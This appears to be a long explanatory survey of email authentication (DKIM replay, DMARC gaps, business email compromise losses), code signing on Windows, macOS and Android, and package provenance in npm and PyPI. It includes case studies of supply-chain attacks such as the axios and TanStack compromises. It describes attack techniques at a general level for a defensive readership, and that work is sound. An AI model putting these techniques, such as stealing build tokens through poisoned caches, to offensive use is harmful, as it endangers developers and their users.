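DKIM's designers knew replay was possible in theory, but the IETF working draft *DKIM Replay Problem Statement and Scenarios* describes it as commonplace. Attackers look for an account at a domain with a good reputation, because spam filters use the signing domain to predict whether mail is wanted. Clayton and colleagues add that replay gets around any limit a provider sets on how many messages each user can send, because only the first copy passes through the provider's servers.

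In April 2025 Nick Johnson, a software developer, received a phishing email from `no-reply@google.com` that looked like a security alert. The attackers had misused Google's system for connecting outside applications to user accounts, and so obtained a message that Google's servers had signed. Gmail showed no warning and placed the email in the same thread as real security alerts. The link led to a copy of a Google support page on `sites.google.com`, where any user can publish, rather than to `accounts.google.com`.

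Google at first told Johnson that the feature was "working as intended" and later worked on a fix, according to *Google no reply dkim phishing scam*, an unofficial copy of a Verge report on thevergetoday.pages.dev. The copy also says that PayPal users had received similar mail a month earlier.

Receivers could stop most replays by requiring an aligned SPF result as well as a DKIM signature, but this would also block most forwarded mail. Under the proposed DKIM2, every forwarder signs, so a large provider could count how many copies of one original message reached its users through an intermediary. It could then check whether the message carried the flag that honest mailing lists would add to announce multiple copies. Clayton and colleagues concede that counting doesn't help a receiver that sees only one copy, as a small company's server often would.

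### Receivers that deliver mail after it fails

Hu and Wang had got forged mail into the inbox at 33 of 35 providers. In *Weak Links in Authentication Chains*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2020) repeated those tests on 30 services. Of these, 23 rejected mail that failed SPF or DMARC, and the other seven marked it as spam. Most of the weaknesses that Hu and Wang reported had disappeared within two years. The comparison is rough because the two lists of providers differ, but it suggests a large improvement.

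Shen and colleagues then looked for ways around the checks and found 14, nine of them new. Some worked when a message was sent, others when a server received or forwarded it, and others when a mail program displayed it. In many, the server and the mail program interpreted an oddly written header differently, so the server authenticated one address and the mail program showed another.

All 30 services and all 23 mail programs the team tested were vulnerable to at least one method. These results overstate the risk, because the team tested how addresses were displayed by placing messages directly in the mailbox. A mail program could therefore count as vulnerable even if a spam filter would have stopped the message. Eleven companies, including Google, Yahoo and Apple, responded positively to the team's reports.

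Complicated mail routes still let through mail that fails authentication. In 2026 Microsoft reported that criminals had exploited this weakness more since May 2025. It affects organisations that route incoming mail through another filtering service or their own server before it reaches Microsoft 365. If the administrator has not configured the connection correctly, Microsoft's software cannot properly judge whether a message is forged. In one example, the software recorded SPF and DMARC failures but took no action.

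The forgers in these cases used the victim's own domain, so the mail seemed to come from a colleague. One group wrote to accounting departments under the chief executive's name and asked them to pay an invoice, which in one sample was for $9,860. Most messages in that campaign included the invoice, a tax form and a letter supposedly from a bank. In the example Microsoft analysed, the company's DMARC policy was `none`, and the message reached the inbox.

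Microsoft says it detects most of these attempts and that customers who route incoming mail directly to Microsoft 365 are not affected. It recommends that other customers use a strict SPF record, `p=reject` and correctly configured connections. The 2026 standard advises against `p=reject` for domains whose staff post to mailing lists, so companies with such domains have good reason to configure their connections first.

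### Losses from business email compromise

In business email compromise, a criminal poses as an executive, supplier or lawyer, or takes over that person's account, to get somebody to send money. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) gives three years of complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center:

| Year | Complaints | Reported losses |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 21,489 | $2.95 billion |
| 2024 | 21,442 | $2.77 billion |
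| 2025 | 24,768 | $3.05 billion |

Google and Yahoo began to enforce their sender rules in 2024, and Microsoft in 2025. Losses in 2025 were still slightly higher than in 2023, but the FBI's figures can't show whether authentication reduced them, because they don't separate forged domains from lookalike domains, misleading display names and hijacked accounts. In one case from 2025, a property buyer in Missouri received what the FBI calls a compromised email from a "title company", with instructions to wire more than $1.3 million. DMARC could not have stopped this message if it came from a hijacked account. In another case that year, buyers sent over $449,000 after receiving an email that impersonated their attorneys. DMARC might have stopped that email, but only if the criminal used the attorneys' exact domain, and the FBI doesn't say whether that happened.

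The totals also leave out victims who did not complain to the FBI, and a few very large transfers can change them noticeably. Above all, nobody knows how much criminals would have stolen if receivers had accepted the forgeries they refused.

The same caution applies to figures that seem to favour authentication. Complaints to the FBI about phishing and spoofing fell from 298,878 in 2023 to 193,407 in 2024, the year Google's and Yahoo's rules took effect. But that category includes text messages and phone calls, which email authentication doesn't affect.

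### Harder forgery and more reliable reputations

Defenders of email authentication can fairly say that it was meant to make forging an exact domain harder, and that it did. The most direct evidence is the change between Hu and Wang's tests and those of Shen and colleagues. Liu and colleagues also found that Outlook put directly sent forgeries in the spam folder even when the domain's policy was `none`, and that Gmail, Zoho and Onet added a warning when they delivered such mail. The EchoSpoofing attackers tested Proofpoint customers one by one and maintained a stock of Microsoft accounts, which they would not have needed to do if they could have reached the same inboxes by writing "disney.com" in the From line on their own server.

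A criminal who has to use a lookalike domain is also easier to catch. Ana may notice that at least one character of his address is wrong, and her provider can see that the domain is a week old.

The larger benefit is that receivers can keep a separate record for each authenticated domain. Suppose Ana's provider gets 10,000 messages a day with `northbank.example` in the From line, of which the bank sent 9,000 and forgers sent 1,000. Without authentication, the provider knows only that a tenth of this mail is fraudulent. If it blocks the name, it loses 9,000 genuine messages, and if it trusts the name, it delivers 1,000 forgeries. With authentication, it can count the 9,000 toward the bank's reputation and judge the rest on other evidence. Herr and Levine treat mail that passes as part of a stream reliably associated with the domain, and say that mail that fails should not affect the domain's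 reputation.

Before SPF and DKIM, receivers judged senders mainly by the internet address of the sending server. But a company gets new addresses when it changes its mail provider, and it may share them with hundreds of other senders. Its domain stays the same, so a good or bad record can build up over years. Once enough users have reported mail from `parcel-notices.example`, a provider can block all mail signed by that domain, whichever server sends it.

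The criminal can then register another domain for a few euros. Receivers therefore have to be wary of every new domain, so a new shop's first newsletters may go to spam even if its records are correct.

Reputation also gives criminals a reason to use somebody else's name. The EchoSpoofing attackers benefited from the reputations of Disney, Proofpoint and Microsoft, and whoever re-sent the Google alert benefited from Google's. A provider that relies on a domain's reputation therefore relies on the owner, and on every company that sends or signs mail for the owner, to control who can use the name. Disney's published records were in order throughout the campaign, but the weak setting was on servers that Proofpoint ran.

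## Code signing on Windows, macOS and Android

Code signing lets an operating system check which publisher a program came from and whether anyone has changed it since. Microsoft introduced it on Windows in 1996 as an option. Since then, Microsoft, Apple and Google have each moved towards warning about or blocking programs whose publisher they cannot identify. Mistakes can do more harm than in email, because a malicious program can act on its own once it runs, and a blocked program may be its publisher's whole business.

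### How a publisher signs a program

Suppose North Bank offers its business customers a payments program for Windows. The bank and the customer's computer go through these steps:

1. The bank generates a key pair and applies to a certificate authority. The authority looks the company up in an official register and confirms that the applicant acts for it. It then issues a certificate, a signed file that contains the bank's name, its public key and the dates between which the certificate is valid.
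2. The bank's software signs a hash of the program and attaches the signature and certificate to the file. The hash leaves out the part of the file that holds the signature, since adding the signature would otherwise change the hash.
3. A timestamp service signs a statement of when the signature existed, and the bank attaches that too.
4. When a customer opens the program, Windows verifies the signature and checks that the certificate leads back to an authority Microsoft trusts.
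5. Windows checks whether the authority has revoked the certificate, which means withdrawing it before it expires.

The timestamp matters because people use programs for longer than certificates last. If $t$ is the time in the timestamp, the signature remains good as long as

$$t_{\text{issued}} \le t \le t_{\text{expires}} \quad\text{and, after a revocation,}\quad t < t_{\text{revoked}}.$$

A program that the bank signed in 2024 can still pass in 2030 because the condition does not depend on today's date. Without a timestamp, the signature becomes invalid when the certificate expires.

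### Windows adds reputation to the signature

Microsoft introduced its signing system, Authenticode, with Internet Explorer 3. The browser showed the publisher's name and left the user to decide whether to run the program. Users could also run unsigned programs.

Microsoft first required signatures on drivers, the programs that control hardware, because drivers run in the kernel, the core of the operating system, and can do almost anything there. The 64-bit versions of Windows Vista, released to consumers in 2007, would not load unsigned kernel drivers. From 2016, developers of new drivers for Windows 10 had to submit them to Microsoft for its own signature.

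For ordinary programs, Microsoft chose a softer method, SmartScreen, which it extended to downloaded programs in Internet Explorer 9 in 2011 and built into Windows 8 in 2012. When someone opens a downloaded program, SmartScreen uses an online service to check the records of the file's hash and the publisher's certificate. If neither has a good record, Windows displays a warning and hides the button for running the program behind a "More info" link, even if the program has a valid signature.

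Suppose Ravi, a hobbyist, writes a free program that prints choir parts. If he doesn't sign it, any good record is tied to the hash of one file, and each new version has a new hash and so starts without a record. If he signs it, the record of earlier versions can carry over through his certificate. But North Bank, with thousands of customers, may build up a record within days, while Ravi, with forty users, may never build one.

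For years a publisher could skip the wait by buying an "extended validation" certificate, for which the authority checked the company more closely. Microsoft ended that advantage in 2024. In 2022 it had added Smart App Control, which is stricter than SmartScreen, to Windows 11. When switched on, Smart App Control blocks unsigned programs that Microsoft's service does not recognise as safe, and the user gets no button to run them anyway.

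### Apple adds a scan

Apple introduced Gatekeeper with OS X Mountain Lion in July 2012. By default it let people open downloaded programs only if they came from Apple's store or carried a signature made with a Developer ID, a certificate that only Apple issues. Developers get one by joining a programme that costs $99 a year. A user could still open an unsigned program by holding the Control key while clicking it.

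A Developer ID identifies the publisher but not what the program does, so in 2018 Apple introduced notarisation. The developer uploads the signed program to Apple, whose software scans it for known malicious content and signing errors. If the scan finds none, Apple issues a ticket that the developer can attach to the program. Gatekeeper looks for the ticket when a user first opens the program, and checks with Apple's servers if it isn't attached. macOS Catalina required notarisation by default for newly built software from October 2019, although Apple relaxed some of the conditions until February 2020. In 2024 macOS Sequoia removed the Control-click shortcut for opening software that isn't notarised, so users now have to approve it in the system settings.

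The scan is automatic and can miss malware. In August 2020 the security researcher Patrick Wardle reported that Apple had notarised copies of Shlayer, common Mac malware that installs unwanted advertising software. Apple revoked the certificates, but within days the same campaign was distributing newly notarised copies.

### Malware with valid signatures

The best-known signed malware is Stuxnet, a worm discovered in June 2010 that damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Its drivers carried valid signatures from Realtek, a Taiwanese chip company. In July researchers found a related driver with a signature from JMicron, which had offices in the same science park as Realtek. The attackers had evidently obtained both companies' private keys. The certificate authority, VeriSign, revoked both certificates that month.

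Seven years later, *Certified Malware* (Kim, Kwon and Dumitraș, 2017) showed that ordinary criminals also signed their malware. Of 325 signed samples, 189 had valid signatures, made with 111 different certificates. Kim and colleagues attributed most of the certificates to stolen keys and others to criminals who had obtained them under a real company's name or through a shell company. When they wrote, certificate authorities had revoked only 27 of the 111.

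The signatures on the other 136 samples were malformed. Anyone can copy a signature from a legitimate program onto a malicious one, and Windows will reject the copied signature. But when Kim and colleagues copied signatures onto ransomware, some antivirus products stopped detecting files they had previously detected. Those products evidently treated a file as safer because it had a signature, without properly checking that signature.

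Criminals could soon buy a certificate instead of stealing a key. In *Issued for Abuse*, Kozák, Kwon and colleagues (2018) studied four leading underground sellers and a collection of recently signed malware. They concluded that in 2017 buying certificates from such sellers had overtaken both theft and direct applications to certificate authorities. They also found that Microsoft's SmartScreen was a growing reason for the demand, because its warnings made unsigned malware less effective.

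Microsoft later became an issuer too. Its Trusted Signing service keeps the developer's key on Microsoft's servers and issues certificates that last only three days. In March 2025 BleepingComputer reported, in *Microsoft Trust Signing service abused to code-sign malware*, that criminals were using the service to sign malware. The short lifetime did not stop them, because a timestamped signature stays valid after its certificate expires, just as it does for honest publishers.

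In October 2025 Microsoft announced that it had revoked more than 200 certificates used by a ransomware group it calls Vanilla Tempest. The group had set up fake download pages for Microsoft Teams that gave visitors a signed installer. The installer opened a back door called Oyster, which the group used to deploy Rhysida ransomware. The group had used Trusted Signing as well as certificates from SSL.com, DigiCert and GlobalSign, so closer checks by any one of these issuers would not have been enough to stop it.

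### Revocation can disable honest programs

An authority that revokes a stolen certificate has to choose the date from which the revocation applies. Suppose a thief copied North Bank's key on 1 March and the bank noticed on 1 June:

| Date from which the revocation applies | The bank's programs signed in January | The bank's programs signed in April | The thief's malware signed in April |
|---|---|---|---|
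| 1 January | stop working | stop working | stops working |
| 1 March | keep working | stop working | stops working |
| 1 June | keep working | keep working | keeps working |

The middle row is the best choice, though customers who installed the April version still lose a program that nobody tampered with. The bank also often doesn't know when the theft took place. In *The Broken Shield* (2018), Kim and colleagues found that authorities had sometimes set the date too late, so signatures on malware remained valid after the revocation. They also found that revocation data wasn't always distributed properly, which left some computers trusting revoked certificates.

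GitHub, which hosts software projects, faced this choice after an intruder copied its encrypted signing certificates in December 2022. It had no evidence that anyone had decrypted or used them, but it revoked them as a precaution on 2 February 2023, only three days after warning users. Several recent Mac versions of its desktop program and two versions of its text editor, Atom, then stopped working until users installed another version.

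Checking for revocation causes failures of its own. On 12 November 2020, Apple's revocation server became slow, and programs on Macs around the world took minutes to open or did not open at all. If a computer gets no answer from the server, the operating system usually runs the program anyway, which helps an attacker who blocks the connection. Refusing to run it would make every program depend on that server.

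Short-lived certificates limit the effect of a revocation. If each certificate covers three days of signing, revoking one affects only what the publisher signed in those days. Apple can also withdraw the notarisation ticket for a single version of a program without affecting the developer's other releases.

### Stricter certificate rules and who pays for them

The CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and software companies agree on common rules, has tried to make signing keys harder to steal. Many developers used to keep the key in an ordinary file, which malware could copy. Since 1 June 2023 publishers have had to keep the private keys for all publicly trusted code-signing certificates in certified hardware, such as a USB token or a signing service's protected server, which signs without releasing the key. Since 1 March 2026 new certificates have been valid for at most 460 days,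 down from 39 months.

The hardware rule addresses the key copying that Kim and colleagues often found. It does little to stop a criminal who buys a certificate in a shell company's name, since he can also buy the token, or an intruder who can send files to a company's signing server.

North Bank can easily afford a signing service, but Ravi would typically pay a few hundred dollars a year for a certificate to sign a program he gives away. He also has to prove his identity more often than before, and he cannot copy the key from a USB token to the online service that builds his releases. If SmartScreen treats his new certificate as unknown, his users may see warnings again after each renewal.

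There are cheaper options. Microsoft's signing service started at about $10 a month, though Microsoft initially offered it only in some countries. The SignPath Foundation signs open-source programs for free, but it uses its own certificate, so users see the foundation's name as the publisher instead of Ravi's.

### Android asks for the developer's identity

Android has always required a signature on every app, but developers make their own certificates and nobody has to verify the name on them. The phone uses the signature mainly to check that an update was signed with the same key as the installed version. Google began to verify the identity of developers in its own store, Google Play, in 2023, but developers who distributed their apps elsewhere could remain anonymous.

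On 25 August 2025 Google announced that it would end this on certified devices, which ship with Google's services. F-Droid, a store for free and open-source apps, puts these at more than 95% of Android devices outside China, according to The Hacker News' *Google Sets Sept. 30 Deadline for Android Developer Verification in Four Countries* (2026). Google would confirm who the developer was without reviewing the app. In *A new layer of security for certified Android devices*, Frey (2025) compares this to an identity check at an airport, which is separate from the search of the luggage. A criminal whose app Google had removed could then no longer return immediately under another name.

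Frey also reported that Google had found over 50 times more malware from sources on the open internet than on Google Play. This is evidence that sideloading, installing apps from outside an official store, is riskier. It doesn't show that identity checks account for the difference, because Google also scans and reviews the apps in its store.

To register, a developer verifies their identity and then links it to each app. According to Google's *Android developer verification*, the developer makes this link using the package name, which uniquely identifies the app. Google's *Register on Android Developer Console* requires the developer to enter the package name and a fingerprint of the signing certificate and, for an existing app, also to sign a copy with the private key. Full registration requires government identification and a one-time $25 fee.

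#### Why F-Droid could not simply register

F-Droid's process conflicts with this scheme. Its volunteers review an app's public source code, compile it and sign the result with F-Droid's key, as It's FOSS's *Google Says Developer Verification Makes Android Safer* explains. If Ravi wrote an Android version of his choir program, users who got it from F-Droid would have a copy with F-Droid's signature.

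Somebody has to register that copy. If F-Droid registered it, it would claim Ravi's package name as its own, which it says it has no right to do. If Ravi registered it, he would have to give Google his identity to distribute a free app through a store unconnected to Google, and F-Droid says it cannot compel thousands of independent developers to agree to that. F-Droid warned in 2025 that the rule "will end the F-Droid project" in its existing form, according to heise's *F-Droid*. TechRepublic's *Open-Source Android Apps at Risk Under Google’s New Decree* reports that F-Droid also expected to lose the ability to update apps people had already installed.

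Other critics objected to giving one company a register of nearly all Android developers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argued that a driving licence reveals little about whether an app is safe, and expected some developers to leave Android. According to Nextcloud, a signatory that makes file-sharing software, more than 30 organisations signed an open letter to Google. CADE's *Civil society groups oppose Google’s planned mandatory developer registration for Android* reports that the signatories included the Tor Project and the Free Software Foundation, and that they asked Google to drop the registration requirement for apps distributed outside its store.

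The campaign site Keep Android Open objects on security grounds that malware authors can register, while dissidents and independent developers often can't. The history of Windows supports the first claim, since criminals there bought certificates in other people's names. But Frey's argument concerns repeat offenders, and a rule that requires money and effort for every new identity may still reduce the number of attempts they make. The rule would also harm developers who have good reason to stay anonymous, such as those who write privacy tools under an authoritarian government.

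#### What Google conceded

After the criticism from developers and advocacy groups, Google kept the requirement but in March 2026 announced an "advanced flow" that lets people install apps from unverified developers (Constantinescu, 2026, *Google adds 24-hour Android sideloading process for unverified apps*). The user turns on the developer settings, confirms that nobody is coaching them, restarts the phone, waits a day and then confirms the choice with a fingerprint, face or PIN. The permission lasts for seven days or indefinitely.

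Google designed the delay to counter scams in which a criminal stays on the phone and talks the victim through each security warning. The restart cuts off the call and any remote access, and the wait gives the victim time to think or ask someone. The criminal could call again the next day, but the scam relies on panic, which would have faded by then.

Keep Android Open counts nine steps and calls the process a deterrent. It also objects that the process runs through Google Play Services, which Google can change without updating the operating system. In a poll by the news site Android Authority, 82% of respondents called the approach overkill or said it made Android less open (Keverenge, 2026, *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*). The site's readers are probably keener on sideloading than most phone owners.

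The advanced flow began to reach phones in August 2026, according to Android Authority's *Google begins rolling out Android's controversial new sideloading flow* (2026). Developers can also avoid the wait by installing an app from a computer with Android Debug Bridge, a programming tool. For students and hobbyists, Google created free accounts that require no government identification. These accounts first let a developer share apps with up to 20 devices, and Google later raised the limit to 50, according to Pogorelec's *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (2026). Ravi's forty users would now fit within the limit, with room for ten more.

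#### What took effect in September 2026

The rule came into force on 30 September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, on certified devices with Android 7 or later. Frey had announced that it would cover any app on a certified device in those countries, but the first phase applies only to apps from seven participating stores. These are Google Play and the stores of Samsung, Honor, Oppo, Xiaomi, vivo and Transsion, and do not include F-Droid.

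*Android’s controversial sideloading rules go global in January* (Simons, 2026) reports that Google will begin the worldwide rollout in January 2027 with the same seven distributors and extend it to all sources of apps over several months. Google says that registered apps account for over 99% of Android installs. Popular apps dominate that figure, and Google registered many of them automatically because their developers had already verified themselves on Google Play. Thousands of apps with forty users each could remain unregistered while barely changing it. The figure also measures compliance, not whether fewer people have lost money to fraudulent apps.

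Mehta (2026) reported in *F-Droid's biggest update in a decade is coming despite Google's sideloading crackdown* that F-Droid was still operating in September 2026, when it announced a rewritten version 2.0 of its app, and that it still described the rule as a threat. Google has since published instructions for registering apps on open-source stores and built software that lets a store register apps on a developer's behalf. These make registration easier for developers who are willing to identify themselves. To install apps from developers who are not, F-Droid's users will have to go through the advanced flow once the rule reaches their installations in 2027.

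## Signed packages in open-source registries

Windows, macOS and Android check a program when a user installs or opens it. By then, its developer has usually built it from many packages, which are pieces of code that other people publish in online registries. The main registries are npm for JavaScript, PyPI (the Python Package Index) for Python, and Maven Central for Java. Their rules on signatures have differed widely, which makes it possible to compare the results.

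Suppose Ravi's choir program uses a package that makes web requests. His package manager, the tool that installs packages, downloads it and every package it depends on, often choosing the newest compatible version. If an attacker has put malicious code in that version, the code may run on Ravi's computer during installation and end up in the copies he gives his users. Commercial programs in a 2023 study by the software company Synopsys contained an average of 595 open-source packages, so developers can hardly inspect them all.

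### Four registries with different rules

*Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024) examined signatures from 2015 to 2023. Maven Central has required signatures since 2005. PyPI accepted them, but in 2018 it removed the parts of its website that encouraged them. Both registries used PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), an older system in which people generate their own keys and usually publish the public keys on key servers. Docker Hub, which distributes programs bundled with everything they need to run, had an optional signing tool built into Docker's software. Hugging Face, a registry of AI models, let developers sign individual changes and had no signing policy.

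The results for 2023 were:

| Registry | Signing | Items signed | Signatures that verified | Items with a signature that verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central | required | 97.1% | 72.9% | 70.8% |
| Docker Hub | optional, with its own tool | 1.0% | 100% | 1.0% |
| PyPI | discouraged, then dropped in May | 0.2% | 48.4% | 0.1% |
| Hugging Face | optional | 0.1% | 23.9% | 0.01% |

The last column is the product of the two before it. On Maven Central and PyPI, nearly all failures involved the public key, which had expired, been revoked or was missing from the key servers. Schorlemmer and colleagues counted an expired key as a failure even if it was valid when the maintainer signed, which makes Maven Central look worse than it was. But maintainers made 16.8% of these signatures after the key had expired. Docker Hub's perfect score means only that its tool does not let anyone upload a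 broken signature.

Schorlemmer and colleagues conclude that a registry's rules determine how many packages are signed and its tools determine how many of those signatures work. They recommend that other registries require signing and provide a dedicated tool for it; none of the four registries they studied did both. News of attacks had no measurable effect on signing rates, which did not rise even after the 2020 SolarWinds attack, in which intruders reached thousands of organisations through a software update.

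The case for a mandate rests on a single registry, whose rule was already ten years old at the start of the data, and on the assumption that maintainers behave alike everywhere. Still, Java maintainers would have to behave very differently from others to explain a gap between 97% and 1%. A more serious limit is that Maven Central's rule applies only to publishers. The standard Java build tool, also called Maven, does not check PGP signatures unless a developer adds a plug-in, so more than a quarter of the signatures could fail verification without disrupting anyone's work.

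### Why PyPI dropped PGP

On 23 May 2023 PyPI began to ignore any PGP signatures that maintainers uploaded. *Removing PGP from PyPI* (Stufft, 2023) explains the decision using data from three years of uploads, in which maintainers submitted about 50,000 signatures made with 1,069 keys. About 30% of the keys were not on the major key servers, and nearly half of the rest had expired or could not be linked to an identity. Only 36% of the 1,069 keys could be meaningfully verified. Even if those keys had made every signature, the signatures would have covered only 0.3% of the files uploaded in that time.

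Users would almost certainly have noticed so many unusable signatures if they had been checking them. It seems that hardly anyone was, and PyPI itself had accepted signatures it could not verify.

Some programmers objected to the removal. One, replying in the forum thread *GPG Signature support removed from PyPI*, blamed the low use partly on PyPI's administrators, who had hinted for years that they would remove the feature. Barker (2023) wanted PyPI to keep PGP until a replacement was ready, which took another eighteen months. Users probably lost little in the meantime, because few files had a signature they could verify.

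### Signing without a long-lived key

The replacement starts with trusted publishing, in which a registry accepts uploads from a particular build system instead of from anyone who holds a password or token. Many projects build their packages on GitHub Actions, a service that runs a project's scripts, called workflows, on GitHub's machines. If Ravi publishes part of his program on PyPI as `choir-parts`, the process is as follows:

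1. Ravi tells PyPI that the workflow `release.yml` in his GitHub repository may publish this package.
2. When he releases a version, GitHub runs the workflow and gives it an identity token, a short-lived signed statement that names the repository, workflow and branch.
3. PyPI compares the token with Ravi's registration. If they match, it returns a credential that can upload this package for a few minutes.
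4. The publishing software generates a new key pair and contacts Sigstore, a free signing service. Sigstore's certificate authority issues a short-lived certificate that connects the key to the workflow, much as other authorities connect a key to a company.
5. The software signs a statement about the file, records the signature in a public log and discards the private key.
6. PyPI verifies the statement, refuses the upload if verification fails, and otherwise publishes the statement with the file.

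This statement is a provenance attestation, which says which source code and build system a package came from. In simplified form, Ravi's would contain:

```
file:        choir_parts-2.1.0.tar.gz
hash:        sha256:(hash of the file)
repository:  ravi/choir-parts on GitHub
workflow:    release.yml, branch main
commit:      (the exact version of the source code)
```

Trail of Bits' *Attestations* (2024) explains that PyPI needs the separate statement because it cannot share the identity token with users. The private key exists so briefly that a thief has little chance to copy it, and Ravi can search the log for signatures he did not authorise. One drawback, as LWN points out, is that everyone depends on a few central providers.

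npm introduced provenance attestations in 2023 and PyPI in 2024. On PyPI, a project that uses trusted publishing with the standard GitHub script produces them by default, according to Sigstore. PyPI (2025) reports that more than 50,000 projects used trusted publishing by the end of 2025. More than 20% of that year's uploads came through it, and 17% of all uploads carried an attestation. By contrast, of the items from 2015 to 2023 that Schorlemmer and colleagues examined, only 1.2% on PyPI had a PGP signature, and only 2.5% on Docker Hub were signed with its tool, which maintainers had to choose to use. Signing spread once maintainers got it as a by-product of a more convenient way to publish.

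Most packages still lack attestations. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, 2026) examined npm, PyPI and the Ruby and Rust registries, and found attestations on the latest version of only 2.0% to 6.6% of packages, depending on the registry. Those figures include many packages that nobody has updated for years. Among npm packages with regular releases, *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) found provenance on 51.4% of popular ones and 25.9% of a broader sample. A package manager that refused every package without provenance would therefore be unusable for most projects.

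### Stolen accounts and missing provenance

On 31 March 2026 an attacker took over an npm account belonging to the lead maintainer of axios, a package for making web requests. Axios has over 100 million downloads a week, and 174,000 other npm packages depend on it. Datadog Security Labs reports that the attacker published two versions of the package, 1.14.1 and 0.30.4, that installed a program for controlling the victim's computer remotely. npm removed both versions after about three hours.

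The genuine version 1.14.0 had come through trusted publishing, but the malicious versions had no provenance. Anyone comparing them could have seen this, yet npm still distributed and installed the malicious versions. According to VentureBeat, the project had kept an old publishing token alongside trusted publishing, and npm had no rule against releases without provenance from projects whose earlier releases had it. A security scanner flagged the malware within six minutes, but the first infections came after 89 seconds.

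npm's own package manager verifies provenance when a user runs a separate command, `npm audit signatures`. Microsoft's registry NuGet has a similar gap, since its package manager does not by default require the registry's signature at installation, as *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) notes. Like a DMARC record with `p=none`, such signatures help people who look at them but do not block anything.

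An alternative package manager, pnpm, could have refused both axios versions. In November 2025 it introduced an optional rule that blocks a version with weaker evidence of origin than an earlier version of the same package. It ranks a trusted publisher highest, then provenance, then no evidence. Santos-Grueiro replayed this rule on 12 attacks that used stolen accounts or tokens, taking one or two packages from the larger campaigns. The table shows the cases from 2025 and 2026 for which the results are clearest, and adds TanStack, where the attacker hijacked the build system instead:

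| Attack | Evidence on earlier releases? | Provenance on malicious releases? | Would pnpm's rule have refused them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| nx, 2025 | yes | no | yes, all 8 |
| chalk and debug, 2025 | no | no | no |
| @ctrl/tinycolor (Shai-Hulud), 2025 | no | no | no |
| posthog-node (Shai-Hulud, second wave), 2025 | no | no | no |
| litellm and telnyx on PyPI, 2026 | no | no | no, if PyPI had such a rule |
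| axios, 2026 | yes | no | yes, both |
| TanStack, 2026 | yes | yes, and valid | no |

Shai-Hulud was a worm, malware that spreads by itself. It stole credentials from infected computers and used them to publish infected versions of more packages. In the two Shai-Hulud packages that Santos-Grueiro replayed, missing provenance was not a sign of tampering because the genuine releases had none either.

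Across all 12 attacks, the rule would have refused 17 of 41 malicious releases. In a larger set of npm attacks, only 17.5% of the packages had earlier evidence for the rule to compare against. The rule also doesn't check whether provenance comes from the right repository. Santos-Grueiro concludes that the attackers could have gotten 15 of the 17 releases past it, either by adding provenance from their own repository or, in the axios case, by registering a new trusted publisher from the stolen account.

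#### Genuine releases that the rule blocks

When Santos-Grueiro tested the rule on the 1,000 most-downloaded npm packages in September 2026, 16 could not be installed. One release caused 14 of these failures: semver 6.3.1, a security fix that a maintainer published by hand in 2023 for people still using an older series. Because newer versions already had provenance, pnpm refused the fix as a "possible package takeover". Mailing lists had the same problem under DMARC, which could give the same result for a genuine message and a forgery.

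Users respond by making exceptions, which can let attackers in. pnpm also refused axios 0.30.3, which the real maintainers had published without provenance. A user who then exempted every version of axios would have admitted the attacker's 0.30.4. Exempting only 0.30.3 would have kept 0.30.4 blocked.

The registry can also refuse a suspicious upload before anyone installs it. npm lets a project reject all uploads that use tokens. This setting would have stopped the 20 malicious releases in Santos-Grueiro's set that attackers published with only a stolen token, but not the other 21, which came from hijacked accounts. Until September 2026, npm allowed each package only one trusted publishing configuration, so some projects still needed a token for releases it didn't cover, according to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026).

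### Malicious releases with valid provenance

Trusted publishing protects against stolen tokens but makes the build system a more valuable target. On 11 May 2026 an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of tools for building web applications, within six minutes. SLSA (2026), a project that defines security levels for software builds, describes the attack:

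1. The attacker proposed a change to TanStack's code. One of the project's workflows automatically ran the proposed code with the project's own permissions.
2. This code planted altered files in a cache, a store of downloaded packages that the release workflow would later reuse.
3. When the release workflow ran, the planted code copied its identity token from the machine's memory and used it to publish to npm.

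The attestations accurately listed the repository, workflow and branch, but they could not show that someone else's code had been running inside the build. SLSA rates npm's built-in provenance at level 2, which authenticates the build service. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds from each other and from the signing credentials, which would have prevented this attack. Level 3 would not help if an attacker persuaded the maintainers to accept malicious source code, because an isolated build would package that code too.

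Tech Times' *Red Hat npm Packages Compromised, 57 More Follow* (2026) reports that attackers hijacked a build pipeline in June and published 32 infected Red Hat packages with valid attestations. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports ten malicious versions in August, all with valid provenance, and Mascellino's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (2026) describes another such package in September. These attacks remain a small minority. Santos-Grueiro counted 4,229 malicious npm versions between April 2023 and September 2026, of which 119 (about 3%) came through the project's own trusted publisher. That share may grow as more projects stop using tokens.

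A waiting period works whether or not a malicious release has provenance. The 41 releases in Santos-Grueiro's set stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours, and a package manager that refused every release less than a day old would have kept out 36 of them. The delay also holds back urgent security fixes, and it works only if scanners or other users find the malware in the meantime. pnpm now waits a day by default, but it still installs a newer version when no older one fits, unless the user makes the rule strict.

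npm also offers staged publishing, which holds a release until a maintainer approves it with a second login step. An attacker who controls the workflow then still cannot publish alone. InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) notes that staged and trusted publishing both remain optional. In the debate it reports, one programmer argued that npm should let authors sign packages with their own keys, as Linux distributions have done since the 1990s. Another replied that Linux distributions are safer because fewer people can publish updates and the updates arrive after a delay, and that a compromised build system would sign malicious packages too.

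Rebuilding each package from its public source code on another machine and comparing the result with the published package would provide an independent check, which could reveal files that an attacker inserted during the original build. Solarin and colleagues tried this on packages from the four registries they studied. Among the rebuilds that finished, between 53% and 87% matched closely enough to count as verified, depending on the registry. Most mismatches had ordinary causes, such as a different version of a build tool, so a package manager that refused every mismatch would block many legitimate packages.

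## Web Bot Auth: agents that sign their web requests

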